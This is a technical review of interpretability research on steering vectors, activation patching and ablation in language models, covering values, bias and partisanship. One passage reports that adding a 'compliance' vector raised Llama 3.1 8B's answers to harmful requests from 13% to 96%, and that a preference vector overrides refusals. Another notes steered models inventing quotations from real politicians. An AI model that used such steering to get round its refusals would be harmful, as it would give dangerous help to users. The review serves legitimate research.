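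How well English vectors work in other languages depends on the model and the steering strength (α). In Qwen2.5-7B, they raised scores in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, with average gains between 1.3 and 2.7 points. In Llama 3.1 8B, both kinds of vector raised scores in all five languages at α = 2. At α = 4, the prompted vectors still raised English scores by 1.0 but lowered Chinese scores by 1.7 and Korean scores by 1.1. In the small Qwen2.5-1.5B, even α = 2 lowered Korean scores by about 1.6.

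### Shared and unique parts

For each value, the unprompted and prompted vectors point in similar but not identical directions. Han and colleagues used two methods to separate what the two vectors share from what is unique to each.

For the steering tests, the researchers subtracted from each vector its projection onto the other. The last two rows of the table show the effects of the remainders. The unprompted vector lost most of its effect on the English questionnaire, while the prompted vector kept more than half. The researchers conclude that prompted vectors carry extra information that makes them more effective. In free-form answers, however, the two remainders were about equally effective (+0.48 and +0.52), so the extra information may have more to do with choosing a point on a rating scale than with the value itself.

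To analyse individual neurons, the researchers used singular value decomposition, which here finds the axis that best fits both vectors and a second axis at right angles to it. If the vectors have length 1 and lie 60 degrees apart, the decomposition gives:

`unprompted = 0.87 s + 0.5 d`
`prompted = 0.87 s − 0.5 d`

The researchers call s the shared axis, d the intrinsic-unique axis and −d the prompted-unique axis. The two "unique" axes are therefore opposite directions along one line, so steering towards one always steers away from the other.

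They then projected the output vector of every MLP neuron onto the plane of s and d and kept the 15% of neurons with the longest projections. A neuron belongs to the shared, intrinsic-unique or prompted-unique group if its projection lies within 30 degrees of s, d or −d, respectively. If output vectors pointed in random directions, each group would get a sixth of these neurons. Shared neurons outnumbered both other groups at every threshold the researchers tried.

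This assignment uses only the network's weights, so the researchers tested the groups by multiplying their activations. The table gives the average change in questionnaire scores across five languages:

| Model | Multiplied by | Shared | Intrinsic-unique | Prompted-unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | +1.44 | +0.39 | +0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | +0.72 | +0.47 | +0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.37 |

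Shared neurons had the largest effect in the two bigger models, though only by a small margin in Llama. In the smallest model, multiplying any group lowered the average score. Only 5% to 9% of the selected neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, depending on the threshold, had descriptions recognisably about values. A neuron can push the model towards a value while responding to something quite different, if its output vector lies partly along the value vector.

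Han and colleagues also tested whether the ten shared axes reproduce Schwartz's circle. They projected the axes onto two dimensions, rotated and rescaled them to match the theoretical arrangement as closely as possible, and scored the fit, where 1 is perfect. For the four higher-order groups of values, the fit was 0.71 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.64 in Llama. But random directions scored 0.56 and 0.53, because four points are easy to fit. For all ten values in Llama, the shared axes scored 0.254 and random directions 0.247. The evidence for the circle is modest in Qwen2.5-7B and weak in Llama.

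### Variety and compliance

Steering with unprompted vectors produced more varied English text than steering with prompted ones in all seven models tested. The researchers measured variety partly by the share of distinct two-token sequences. Even without steering, models write less varied answers when a system prompt tells them to prioritise a value. The vectors thus seem to carry over the level of variety in the texts they came from.

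For the unique parts, the contrast was strong only in Qwen2.5-7B, where 40% of the sequences were distinct with the unprompted part and 20% with the prompted part. In Llama the figures were 40% and 37%, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B they were nearly equal. A share as low as 20% may also mean that the steered model was repeating itself, which would be a loss of fluency rather than a distinctive way of expressing values.

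The prompted vectors are also partly similar across values. Subtracting each value's unprompted vector from its prompted one gives ten difference vectors, with an average cosine of 0.48 between pairs. Han and colleagues suggest that the mean of these differences represents compliance with instructions. To test this, they gave models harmful requests with system prompts encouraging compliance, then added the mean difference vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of harmful requests in the AdvBench collection for which at least one of nine system prompts worked rose from 13% to 96%.

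If the vector represented compliance in general, it should also help with harmless instructions, but the results there are much weaker. Steering raised Llama's accuracy at following instructions about grammatical gender in translation from 46% to 52%, but only at twice the strength used for values in Qwen2.5-7B. On IFEval, which tests simple requirements such as including a keyword, steering cut Llama's accuracy from 30% to 15%. Han and colleagues' explanation is that the vector cannot add abilities the model lacks, but this doesn't account for the drop, since the model met these requirements twice as often without steering. Another possibility they mention, that the vector weakens refusals, fits the results better. Steering towards tradition with a prompted vector could therefore also make a model more willing to answer harmful requests.

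Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, designed a method to limit such side effects. It controls for context when identifying a value vector, so that the vector captures less unrelated material, and uses a gate to keep the intervention to the minimum needed. They report that it controlled ten basic values with the highest success rate of the methods they compared, with no loss of performance or fluency. It also maintained the target value when the prompt asked for the opposite, which is a harder test than steering on a neutral question. Comparisons between methods show which one controls the output best, but not whether its vectors contain only the intended value.

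### A preference vector for choosing tasks

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* gives the clearest steering result, which concerns how a model chooses between two tasks. The researchers offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and used the choices to estimate a utility for each task. They then trained a ridge probe to predict the utilities from hidden states. The probe's weight vector is the preference vector. The probe's predictions for new tasks correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen, and at 0.83 and 0.87 for topics left out of training. Probes trained on a separate text-encoding model did less well, which suggests that the preference vector captures more than the content of the task.

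To test the vector's effect on Gemma's choices, the researchers added it to the hidden states at the tokens of one task and subtracted it at the tokens of the other. As the strength went from −6% to +6% of the average length of the hidden state, the probability that the model chose the task with the added vector rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. The result comes from 150 pairs of tasks, each presented in both orders, so a bias towards the first option cannot explain it. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

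Adding the vector to one task and subtracting it from the other helps rule out a vector that only makes the model more agreeable or changes its style, since that would give the model no reason to choose one task over the other. It doesn't rule out a vector that makes one task more noticeable. The effect was weaker when the researchers steered only one task. When both tasks were harmless, subtracting the vector from one reliably led the model to choose the other, but adding it to one made the model only slightly more likely to choose that task, perhaps because the model already rated most harmless tasks highly.

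The refusal rate stayed close to normal. The researchers limited the strength to 6% after looking at results for a wider range and checking whether the text remained coherent, so those results partly determined the range they reported. They chose the layer using a different set of 50 pairs, which overlapped only slightly with the 150. Steering changed choices most effectively at layer 23, whereas the probe predicted preferences best at layer 32.

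The vector also partly tracks the preferences of personas other than the default assistant. The researchers prompted Gemma to adopt other personas, including an evil one. The evil persona's utilities correlated −0.15 with the assistant's, yet the probe trained on the assistant predicted them with a weak but positive correlation of 0.24. Under the default persona, the probe scored completed harmless tasks higher than harmful ones, and under the evil persona it did the reverse. A probe trained on the text-encoding model did not show this reversal.

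Steering transferred between personas much better than prediction did. With the assistant's vector, the average probability of choosing the steered task went from about 0.05 to 0.95 across six other personas. In open-ended conversations, adding the vector could make the evil persona more evil but had no measurable effect on how evil the default assistant was. Because the vector's effect depends on the persona and it can also override refusals of harmful requests, a developer could not treat it as a direction for good values.

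### Abstract and concrete judgments

In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a direction learned from abstract statements about a value also affects judgments about particular cases. They used ten values, including equality, courage, curiosity and patriotism, and six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For each value, the models explained 400 sentences about it and 400 that were not. GPT-4o rated every word of the explanations for relevance to the value, and they trained a linear probe to predict the ratings from the output of an MLP.

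The researchers then steered along the probe's direction in three tasks. The models judged whether an abstract text was related to the value, judged whether a story was, and chose between two actions in a scenario. Positive steering made them more likely to call a story relevant and to choose the action that expressed the value, and negative steering had the opposite effect. On abstract texts, the average judgment stayed at about 50% at every steering strength. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may work as stable anchors that resist steering.

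A simpler explanation is the choice of texts. The models were almost certain about nearly all the abstract texts, but the researchers had removed the stories and scenarios on which the models were most certain. Suppose steering adds 2 to the log-odds of "relevant" on every text. A story with a probability of 0.5 then rises to 0.88. If half the abstract texts start at 0.998 and half at 0.002, they rise to 0.9997 and 0.015, and their average rises only from 0.500 to 0.507. Zhang and colleagues recognise that the extreme starting points prevent a visible effect. Comparing changes in log-odds, or using abstract texts on which the models are undecided, would help distinguish the two explanations.

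The examples also raise doubts about what steering changed. One story explicitly attributes a scientist's persistence with an unpopular theory to ego rather than courage. Without steering, Qwen3-8B answered that the story was not related to courage. With positive steering, the model answered that the story was related, because it mentions courage and contrasts it with ego. Steering seems to have lowered the model's threshold for answering "yes" rather than improved its grasp of courage.

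A similar concern applies to the choices, because the instructions for writing the scenarios made option A the action that expresses the value. Unless the researchers later varied the order, a vector that only made the model more likely to answer "A" would pass the test. Steering with the vector for a different value would be a good control. Zhang and colleagues did check that each probe responded most strongly to texts about its own value, but that check covers reading the hidden state, not changing it. They also note that steering fails when α is too high.

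### A partisan direction from congressional tweets

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for a political direction in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using 190,491 tweets by members of the United States Congress. At layer 18, a logistic probe scored a randomly chosen Republican tweet higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one about 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the difference in means. Tam steered along the probe's direction, so it is unclear whether the difference in means would have shifted the output more, as it did for Han and colleagues.

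Tam tested the direction on 150 unfinished political statements, pushing the hidden state along it by 15–30% of the state's length. Tam reports example completions rather than a score for the whole set. Given a sentence about raising the minimum wage to $15, the model cited a left-leaning think tank on the benefits to 41 million workers when pushed left, and a libertarian think tank on the cost to families when pushed right.

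In other examples, the model did not consistently argue for the side it was pushed toward. The leftward and rightward pushes both produced arguments against repealing Obamacare. For a sentence about adding seats to the Supreme Court, the leftward push produced an invented statement attributed to Barack Obama opposing the idea, and the rightward push produced an argument that it would be constitutional. The direction may therefore affect an answer's sources and style more reliably than its position.

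Tam also tried five questions with no explicit political content. Steering changed the answers about the American Dream, where to live and the problems of young people, but not those about which car to buy or how to power a home. The last two serve as an informal control, since they show that a push of 15% doesn't change every answer.

The most serious problem was fabrication. Even at the lowest strength, the model invented a quotation and attributed it to a real member of Congress. Tam argues that the direction contains information about who speaks for which side. But the model also invented a newspaper byline when Tam removed the direction, so steering may not be the only cause. Comparing the rate of fabrication with and without steering would show how much steering contributes.

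Steering other parts of the network can also change a model's political answers. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) steered attention heads along difference-in-means directions. This shifted models' answers to the Political Compass Test, a 62-proposition questionnaire, in English, Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

Directional ablation worked less consistently than steering in Tam's experiments. Without the partisan direction, the model described Senator Bernie Sanders neutrally, but it still criticised "Medicare for All" in conservative terms and the repeal of Obamacare in liberal ones. Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy several directions, that later layers may restore it, or that the model's general leaning is spread throughout its weights.

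Zero also may not be neutral. A logistic probe gives the two parties equal odds where w · h + b = 0. Ablation sets w · h to zero, which leaves log-odds of b. If b were 2, the probe would give every ablated state a 0.88 probability of being Republican. Setting w · h to −b instead would avoid this problem.

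## Testing a component by copying and removing activity

In activation patching, researchers run the model on a minimal pair, such as "Returning a lost wallet is morally" and "Keeping a lost wallet is morally", copy one component's output from one run into the other, and check how much the model's verdict changes. The copied activation is one the model itself produced, whereas steering adds a vector that a researcher has built, which at high strengths can put the model in a state that no ordinary prompt would produce.

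### One head and two prompts

For a single attention head, the procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a score. Here it is the log-odds of "acceptable" over "wrong", so a higher score means a more favourable verdict.
2. Run the model on the prompt about returning the wallet and save the head's output. Suppose the score is 0.60.
3. Run the model on the prompt about keeping the wallet. Suppose the score is −0.20.
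4. Run the prompt about keeping the wallet again, but replace the head's output with the saved one. The later layers then work on the changed hidden state.
5. Subtract the score in step 3 from the new score.

If the new score is −0.08, the head's effect is 0.12. The two prompts differ by 0.80, so copying this head closes 15% of the gap. The model still favours "wrong" for keeping the wallet, but by less. Researchers repeat the last two steps for every head in the model and average the effects over many pairs of prompts.

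The choice of prompt pair determines what the test can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that represent the landmark, while copying from an Italian version of the prompt locates those that represent the language. If a component does the same thing on both prompts, copying its output changes nothing. The wallet prompts therefore cannot reveal a head that responds to "morally" and makes the model give a verdict, whatever that verdict is. They also don't show whether a head responds to the wrongness of keeping the wallet or only to the word "keeping".

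### Total, direct and indirect effects

The method came to language models through research on gender bias. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, borrowed it from the study of medical treatments. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its effect through the aspirin, which is called a mediator. In a language model, the change of prompt corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or attention head corresponds to the aspirin.

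Write Y(x, z) for the score when the model runs on prompt x and the component has the value z. Let x be the original prompt and z the component's usual value on it, and let x' and z' be the same for the changed prompt. Then:

`total effect = Y(x', z') − Y(x, z)`
`direct effect = Y(x', z) − Y(x, z)`
`indirect effect = Y(x, z') − Y(x, z)`

If x is the prompt about keeping the wallet, the total effect is 0.80 and the head's indirect effect is 0.12. To measure the direct effect, we run the prompt about returning the wallet with the head's output from the run on x. If the score is then 0.40, the direct effect is 0.60. The direct effect covers every route that bypasses the chosen head, including those through other heads.

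The direct and indirect effects in this example sum to 0.72, not the total effect of 0.80, because the head makes a difference of 0.12 on one prompt and 0.20 (0.60 − 0.40) on the other. They add up to the total only if the head makes the same difference on both prompts.

Vig and colleagues used a ratio instead of a difference. After "The nurse said that", their model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, about 93 in this example. The replacement also removes the occupation, so a component that handles occupations could show an indirect effect too.

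Vig and colleagues found that much of the effect passed through relatively few components in several versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Some components amplified one another's effects, and others worked largely independently. The total effect was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which surprised the researchers because the network is not linear.

### Turning effects into shares

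Researchers often report effects as percentages, and the percentage depends on what they divide by. The table continues the invented example. Each row shows the effect of copying one head, except the last, which adds up the effects of copying each remaining head separately.

| Head | Effect | Share of the 0.80 gap | Share of all the heads' effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 15% | 30% |
| B | 0.08 | 10% | 20% |
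| C | 0.04 | 5% | 10% |
| All others | 0.16 | 20% | 40% |
| Sum | 0.40 | 50% | 100% |

Head A accounts for 15% of the gap and 30% of the heads' summed effects. The share of the gap is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on the other heads. If the model had one more head with an effect of −0.20, the sum would fall to 0.20 and A's share of it would rise to 60%, although A's own effect wouldn't change. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (models that score replies for use in training), divides a patch's effect by the original difference between two replies' scores, so a value of 1 means that the patch removed the model's preference entirely.

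Copying A, B and C together may close more or less than 30% of the gap, the sum of their separate effects. If B only passes on what it receives from A, copying both has the same effect as copying either one, so the sum counts one contribution twice. The sum can also be too small, because two heads may have no effect separately but a large one together.

### What to put in the component's place

Ablation removes a component's contribution, and it doesn't always require a second prompt. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a reference set of texts. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another prompt, which may be a random one or the other half of a minimal pair.

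These replacements can give very different results. Suppose a head adds 1.1 to the score on the prompt about returning the wallet, 0.9 on the prompt about keeping it, and 1.0 on average across a reference set. No later component responds to the head, and the score before ablation is 0.60.

| Replacement | What the head then adds | New score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 | −0.50 | −1.10 |
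| Average output | 1.0 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Output from the other prompt | 0.9 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

Most of what the head adds is nearly constant and has little to do with the act. Zero ablation removes this constant part along with the rest, which reverses the verdict and makes the head look essential. The constant part helps explain the verdict on either act, but only the change of 0.20 helps explain the difference between them.

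Zeroing a component can also disrupt the rest of the network. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) points out that all components share the residual stream, so zeroing an irrelevant one can give later, relevant components inputs unlike any they normally receive. In its experiments, a reduced model needed more components to perform well when zeros, rather than averages, replaced the missing ones. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used zero ablation for its main experiments but repeated them with averages, because zero is an arbitrary value for most components. SAE features are an exception because they are usually zero.

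An average can also be unnatural. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of two neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, which never occurs on any input.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing a component's output with the constant that harms the model's performance least. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage, so the remaining damage comes from losing the component's information about the input, not from a badly chosen constant. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer to substitute outputs from a matched prompt, which tend to keep the model closer to its ordinary states and change only what differs between the prompts. Mueller and colleagues warn that the choice of replacement strongly affects which components appear influential, so researchers who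 claim that a head matters should say which replacement they used.

In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) selected neurons in two ways to study social bias. One method looked for neurons that were often active on biased sentences about a particular subject and rarely on others. The other raised each neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in small steps and estimated how much this widened the gap between a biased and a less biased answer. They then set the selected neurons to zero and measured bias in the model's answers to questions in four languages, where the accompanying text gave too little information to answer the question.

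| Model | Bias score before | Neurons chosen by activity | Neurons chosen by effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

Choosing neurons by their effect worked better in all three models, which supports the earlier point that activity is a poor guide to causal relevance. The comparison somewhat favours this method, because it scores neurons by a change from zero to normal and the test then reverses that change. The bias score is also ambiguous. It is calculated as

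`(1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of biased answers − 1)`

where accuracy is how often the model correctly answers "unknown", and the share covers only the other answers. A model that picked among the three options at random would choose biased and unbiased answers equally often and score 0. The fall to 0.07 in Llama could therefore reflect less bias or damage to the model's ability to answer. Its accuracy on questions with clear answers would help to tell the two apart.

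### Copying in and taking out

Copying a head's output from the run about returning the wallet into the run about keeping it tests whether the head is sufficient to improve the verdict. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising. Copying in the opposite direction, which they call noising, tests whether the head is necessary for the better verdict. In the mediation example, denoising raised the score by 0.12 and noising lowered it by 0.20. Neither change moved the score all the way to the other prompt's score, so the head was only partly sufficient and partly necessary.

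Heimersheim and Nanda use an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" to show how much the results of the two tests can differ. A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when both words are present there. Removing either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Copying the head's activity into a run on random words does nothing, because "Peace" is missing, but copying the neuron's activity fully restores the answer.

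The neuron passes the sufficiency test because its saved activation already contains the result of the head's computation. Similarly, copying a late head's activation could transfer a whole moral verdict from one prompt to another even if that head did not help compute the verdict.

### When two heads do the same job

Suppose that only two heads, A and B, carry the difference between the wallet prompts, which score 0.60 and −0.20. The tests give different results depending on how the heads combine:

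| Intervention | Either head suffices | The better verdict requires both | Their effects add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A into the worse run | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Copy both into the worse run | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Take A out of the better run | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Take both out of the better run | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

If either head alone can produce the verdict, removing them one at a time makes both look irrelevant, as in the earlier example of two heads that back each other up. If the verdict requires both heads, copying in the activity of one at a time changes nothing, so both again look irrelevant. Running both the removal and copying tests avoids these errors when there are two heads.

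Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call the three arrangements OR, AND and ADDER gates. They note that most methods for finding circuits rely only on removal and therefore miss part of every OR gate. Some methods keep one of the interchangeable connections, and which one can depend on the search order or on random starting values. Two researchers could therefore find different circuits that both reproduce the same behaviour in the same model.

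The researchers combined the two tests in GPT-2 small, using unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John visit a shop and John hands someone a drink. The model should name Mary as the recipient. They assigned a connection between components to an OR gate if only copying activity in detected it, to an AND gate if only removing activity did, and to an ADDER gate if both did. Removing one connection from an OR gate then had little effect on the output. This was almost guaranteed, because the researchers had defined OR-gate connections as ones that removal doesn't detect.

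Their comparison with earlier research on the same task showed that the connections in an OR gate almost always came from components with the same function, while AND gates usually joined components with different functions. ADDER gates contributed considerably more to the output than either. This small model therefore appears to have redundancy, but much of its behaviour still comes from contributions that add up, which single-head tests can detect.

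### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers have long known that removing one cause may not remove its effect. *Of Humean Bondage* (Hitchcock, 2003) discusses a case of overdetermination in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and both bullets pierce the heart at the same moment. In the simplest counterfactual theory, which David Lewis proposed in 1973, an effect depends on a cause if it would not have occurred without that cause. The prisoner would still have died if only one soldier had fired, so the death depends on neither shot individually, although it depends on the two together.

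Lewis accepted that only the two shots together caused the death. Other philosophers, including Michael McDermott, consider this a flaw in the theory. Pearl defines two causal relations and holds that only one of them links each shot to the death. Hitchcock thinks the dispute is empty, because everyone agrees about what would have happened if one or both soldiers had held fire. Likewise, for two interchangeable heads, the column of scores in the table contains the facts that matter, whether or not we call each head a cause.

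In preemption, one cause produces an effect that a backup cause would otherwise have produced. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but if she had not thrown it, Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later. Researchers have found the same arrangement in language models. In the task with Mary and John, when they remove a head that copies the name to the output, a "backup head" copies it instead.

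According to Mueller, simple ablation would find the head that normally acts but not its backup. That is true only if the backup is imperfect, because with a perfect backup, removing the main head would leave the answer unchanged, just as the bottle breaks without Suzy. Real backups seem to be imperfect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, removing a head that contributes 0.40 to the score would lower the score by only 0.12, so the test would detect the head but understate its contribution.

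Lewis handled preemption by counting C as a cause of E if a chain of dependence leads from C to E, even if E doesn't depend on C itself. In a transformer, suppose a main head writes a vector to the residual stream, and a backup head in a later layer stays inactive because that vector is present. If a researcher deletes the vector only after the backup's layer, it is too late for the backup to activate, so the verdict changes. The verdict therefore depends on the vector at that point, and the vector depends on the main head, so the main head counts as a cause. This approach doesn't work for overdetermination, because when two heads write equivalent vectors, removing either vector leaves the other in place at every later layer.

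Even if head A affects head B and B affects the verdict, A may have no effect on the verdict. In an example by the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking caused the survival, but it would be odd to say that the boulder caused the survival. Mueller argues that in neural networks A will often have no overall effect even when each link in the chain holds, because A usually has many other routes to the output.

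Another reply is to change what one holds fixed. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) examines Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition, which considers what would happen under interventions on some variables while others remain undisturbed. If the second soldier holds fire, the prisoner's death does depend on the first shot. The corresponding experiment is to remove head B and then test whether the verdict depends on head A.

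Mueller wrote in 2024 that no one had demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model, as opposed to backup behaviour. When several components promote the same answer, each usually adds a measurable amount. The OR gates in GPT-2 small aren't conclusive evidence of overdetermination, because a backup that activates only when needed would produce the same results in those tests.

Removing components one at a time keeps the search manageable but can miss redundant ones. Mueller argues that these misses may be systematic, because models may encode some kinds of concept more redundantly than others. If a model stored its disapproval of theft in one head and its disapproval of cruelty in five interchangeable heads, a researcher who removed one head at a time would find a mechanism for theft but none for cruelty.

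A head can also matter without affecting the answer by itself. Mueller examined a feature in Pythia-70M that helps the model continue numbered lists. Previous research had found the feature but not how the model computes it. By measuring effects on the feature instead of on the model's answer, Mueller found features earlier in the model that detected particular numbers, sequences of numbers and increasing sequences.

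### Intervening on many components at once

Copying in or removing one head's activity at a time can still miss heads that matter. Suppose the model gives the better verdict if heads A and B both carry the right signal, or if C and D both do. Removing A alone doesn't change the verdict because C and D still produce it, and copying in A alone does nothing without B. The same is true of the other three heads, so all four would look irrelevant in both tests. Copying in A and B together would restore the better verdict, and removing A and C together would prevent it.

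Trying every pair of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B would require 523,776 interventions for each pair of prompts, and larger sets quickly become impossible. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, replace this search with a continuous one. They give each component i a number m_i between 0 and 1 and set its output to

`(1 − m_i) × (output computed in this run) + m_i × (output saved from the other prompt)`

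At 0 the component works normally, at 1 the saved output replaces its own, and values in between mix the two. If ℓ is the effect of all these changes together, the algorithm minimises

`1/(1 + ℓ) + λ_1 Σ m_i + λ_2 Σ m_i (1 − m_i)`

The first term rewards a large effect, the second penalises the use of many components, and the third pushes each m_i towards 0 or 1. Every m_i starts at 0.5, and gradient descent adjusts them together while the penalties gradually increase. The search stops when few enough components have an m_i above 0.5. Because the algorithm assesses each head while the others are partly replaced, it can detect a head that matters only in combination with others.

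Yan and colleagues compared this joint search with two simpler ones. One-at-a-time selection tests each component alone and keeps those with the largest effects. Greedy selection builds up a set by adding whichever component helps most at each step. The study measures gender bias as a proportional change, as Vig and colleagues did, so 0 means no effect and 1 means the ratio between the two answers doubled.

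| Model and data | Share of components | One at a time | Greedy | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, heads, WinoGender | 10% | 0.191 | 0.208 | 0.203 |
| GPT-2 medium, heads, WinoGender | 40% | 0.205 | 0.237 | 0.233 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, heads, WinoBias | 10% | 0.279 | not reported | 0.752 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, heads, WinoBias | 40% | 0.415 | not reported | 2.747 |
| GPT-2 small, neurons, Professions | up to 5% | 84.7 | not reported | 146.4 |
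| GPT-2 small, neurons, Professions | up to 15% | 140.8 | not reported | 8,654.8 |

For the heads of GPT-2 medium, the joint search took 1.6 minutes and came close to the result of the greedy search, which took almost six hours. But selecting heads one at a time did almost as well, and a single head already had an effect of 0.189, so interactions between heads seem to matter little in that model. They matter more in Llama 3.2 1B. On WinoGender, the effect of the heads selected one at a time fell from 0.450 to 0.366 as their share rose from 10% to 40%, even though about half of all heads raised the measure. This is hard to explain unless some heads cancel one another's effects. With 10% of the heads on that dataset, however, the joint search did worse than one-at-a-time selection, reaching only 0.366.

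The figures for neurons grow so large partly because of how the effect is measured. If two neurons each double the ratio, each has an effect of 1, but together they quadruple it, for an effect of 3. The joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects even though the neurons add independently on the log-odds scale. Checking for interactions in log-odds would avoid this problem.

The sets of neurons can also change the model's answer more than switching to the other prompt would. In GPT-2 medium, the joint search found a set of at most 5% of the neurons that increased the ratio by a factor of about 68 million on average. In the example by Vig and colleagues, changing "nurse" to "man" increased it by a factor of about 94. Copying the outputs of every head and MLP from the "man" run would only reproduce the model's answer to the "man" prompt. A selected set can have a much larger effect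 because the search keeps components that make "he" more likely and leaves out those that make it less likely. Such a set shows how far an intervention can move the answer, but it doesn't explain the model's ordinary answer. A search meant to explain that answer should reward sets that reproduce the difference between the two prompts and penalise those that overshoot it.

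## Checking that the model normally uses the component

An intervention can change a model's answer through a mechanism that the model doesn't use on ordinary prompts. If a researcher pushes the hidden state far along a "benevolence" direction, later layers may respond in a way they never do on such prompts. The experiment then shows that the direction can control the answer, but not that the model normally uses it. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, propose tests that distinguish control from use.

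### Four claims and their tests

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The component's activity tracks a concept | It does so on new inputs too |
| Control | Changing the component changes the behaviour | An effect at a measured value, compared with the component's natural range |
| Sufficiency | The component's natural values reproduce the behaviour | Installation |
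| Use | The model's own computation depends on the component | Removal or downstream rescue |

Steering supports only the claim of control. The tests for sufficiency and use set the component to values that it took on unedited inputs. They require pairs of matched prompts, a target c_1 on which the behaviour is stronger and a comparison c_0 on which it is weaker. Let Z_1 and Z_0 be the component's values on these prompts, and let Y(c, z) be the average behaviour when the model runs on c with the component set to z. Then:

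`natural contrast = Y(c_1, Z_1) − Y(c_0, Z_0)`
`installation = (Y(c_0, Z_1) − Y(c_0, Z_0)) / natural contrast`
`removal = (Y(c_1, Z_1) − Y(c_1, Z_0)) / natural contrast`

Downstream rescue begins with an edit to an earlier part of the model, which changes both the component and the behaviour on the target prompt. The researcher leaves that edit in place and restores the component to Z_1. If Y_U is the behaviour after the edit and Y_(U+R) the behaviour after the restoration, then:

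`rescue = (Y_(U+R) − Y_U) / (Y(c_1, Z_1) − Y_U)`

The rescue fraction is therefore relative to the earlier edit's effect, not the natural contrast. Che and Li call the installation fraction the sufficiency strength. The use strength is the larger of the removal and rescue fractions, because removal can miss a component that has a backup, and rescue can miss one that works only with others.

Suppose a direction for honesty has the value 1 on the prompt about keeping the wallet, 4 on the prompt about returning it, and never more than 6 on ordinary prompts. The score is again the log-odds of "acceptable" over "wrong".

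| Run | Value of the direction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping, unedited | 1 | −0.20 |
| Keeping, with the value from returning | 4 | 0.00 |
| Returning, unedited | 4 | 0.60 |
| Returning, with the value from keeping | 1 | 0.12 |
| Returning, after an edit in an earlier layer | 1.5 | 0.10 |
| The same, with the direction restored | 4 | 0.30 |
| Keeping, steered | 40 | 2.00 |

The natural contrast is 0.80. Installation gives 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, removal gives 0.48/0.80 = 0.60, and rescue gives 0.20/0.50 = 0.40, so the sufficiency strength is 0.25 and the use strength is 0.60. Steering has by far the largest effect and makes the model approve of keeping the wallet, but it uses a value more than six times the highest that occurs naturally.

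### A feature that steers strongly but carries little

Che and Li's method can also be used to study values, but their numerical results apply only to knowledge and grammar, which is what they tested.

They began with two published SAE features in Gemma 2 2B that distinguish films, songs, cities and basketball players known to the model from unknown ones. They measured abstention, meaning a response that gives no real answer, such as "I don't know". On 400 questions about unknown entities, steering with the "unknown" feature at the published strength raised abstention from 33% to 79%. But this pushed the feature's activation to about 118, while its highest value without steering was 31.7 on a second set of 400 such questions.

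On that second set, the researchers changed the feature only at the last token of the entity's name. Setting it to 15.5, near the top of its usual values, raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of −1.2 to 4.2. Setting it to 118 raised abstention by 12 points. The published method had a larger effect partly because it also edited the tokens after the name.

Copying the feature's values between matched questions about known and unknown entities gave an installation fraction of 0.12 and a removal fraction of 0.07. These estimates come from only 148 pairs, and the interval for installation runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so the feature could still account for up to about a third of the contrast.

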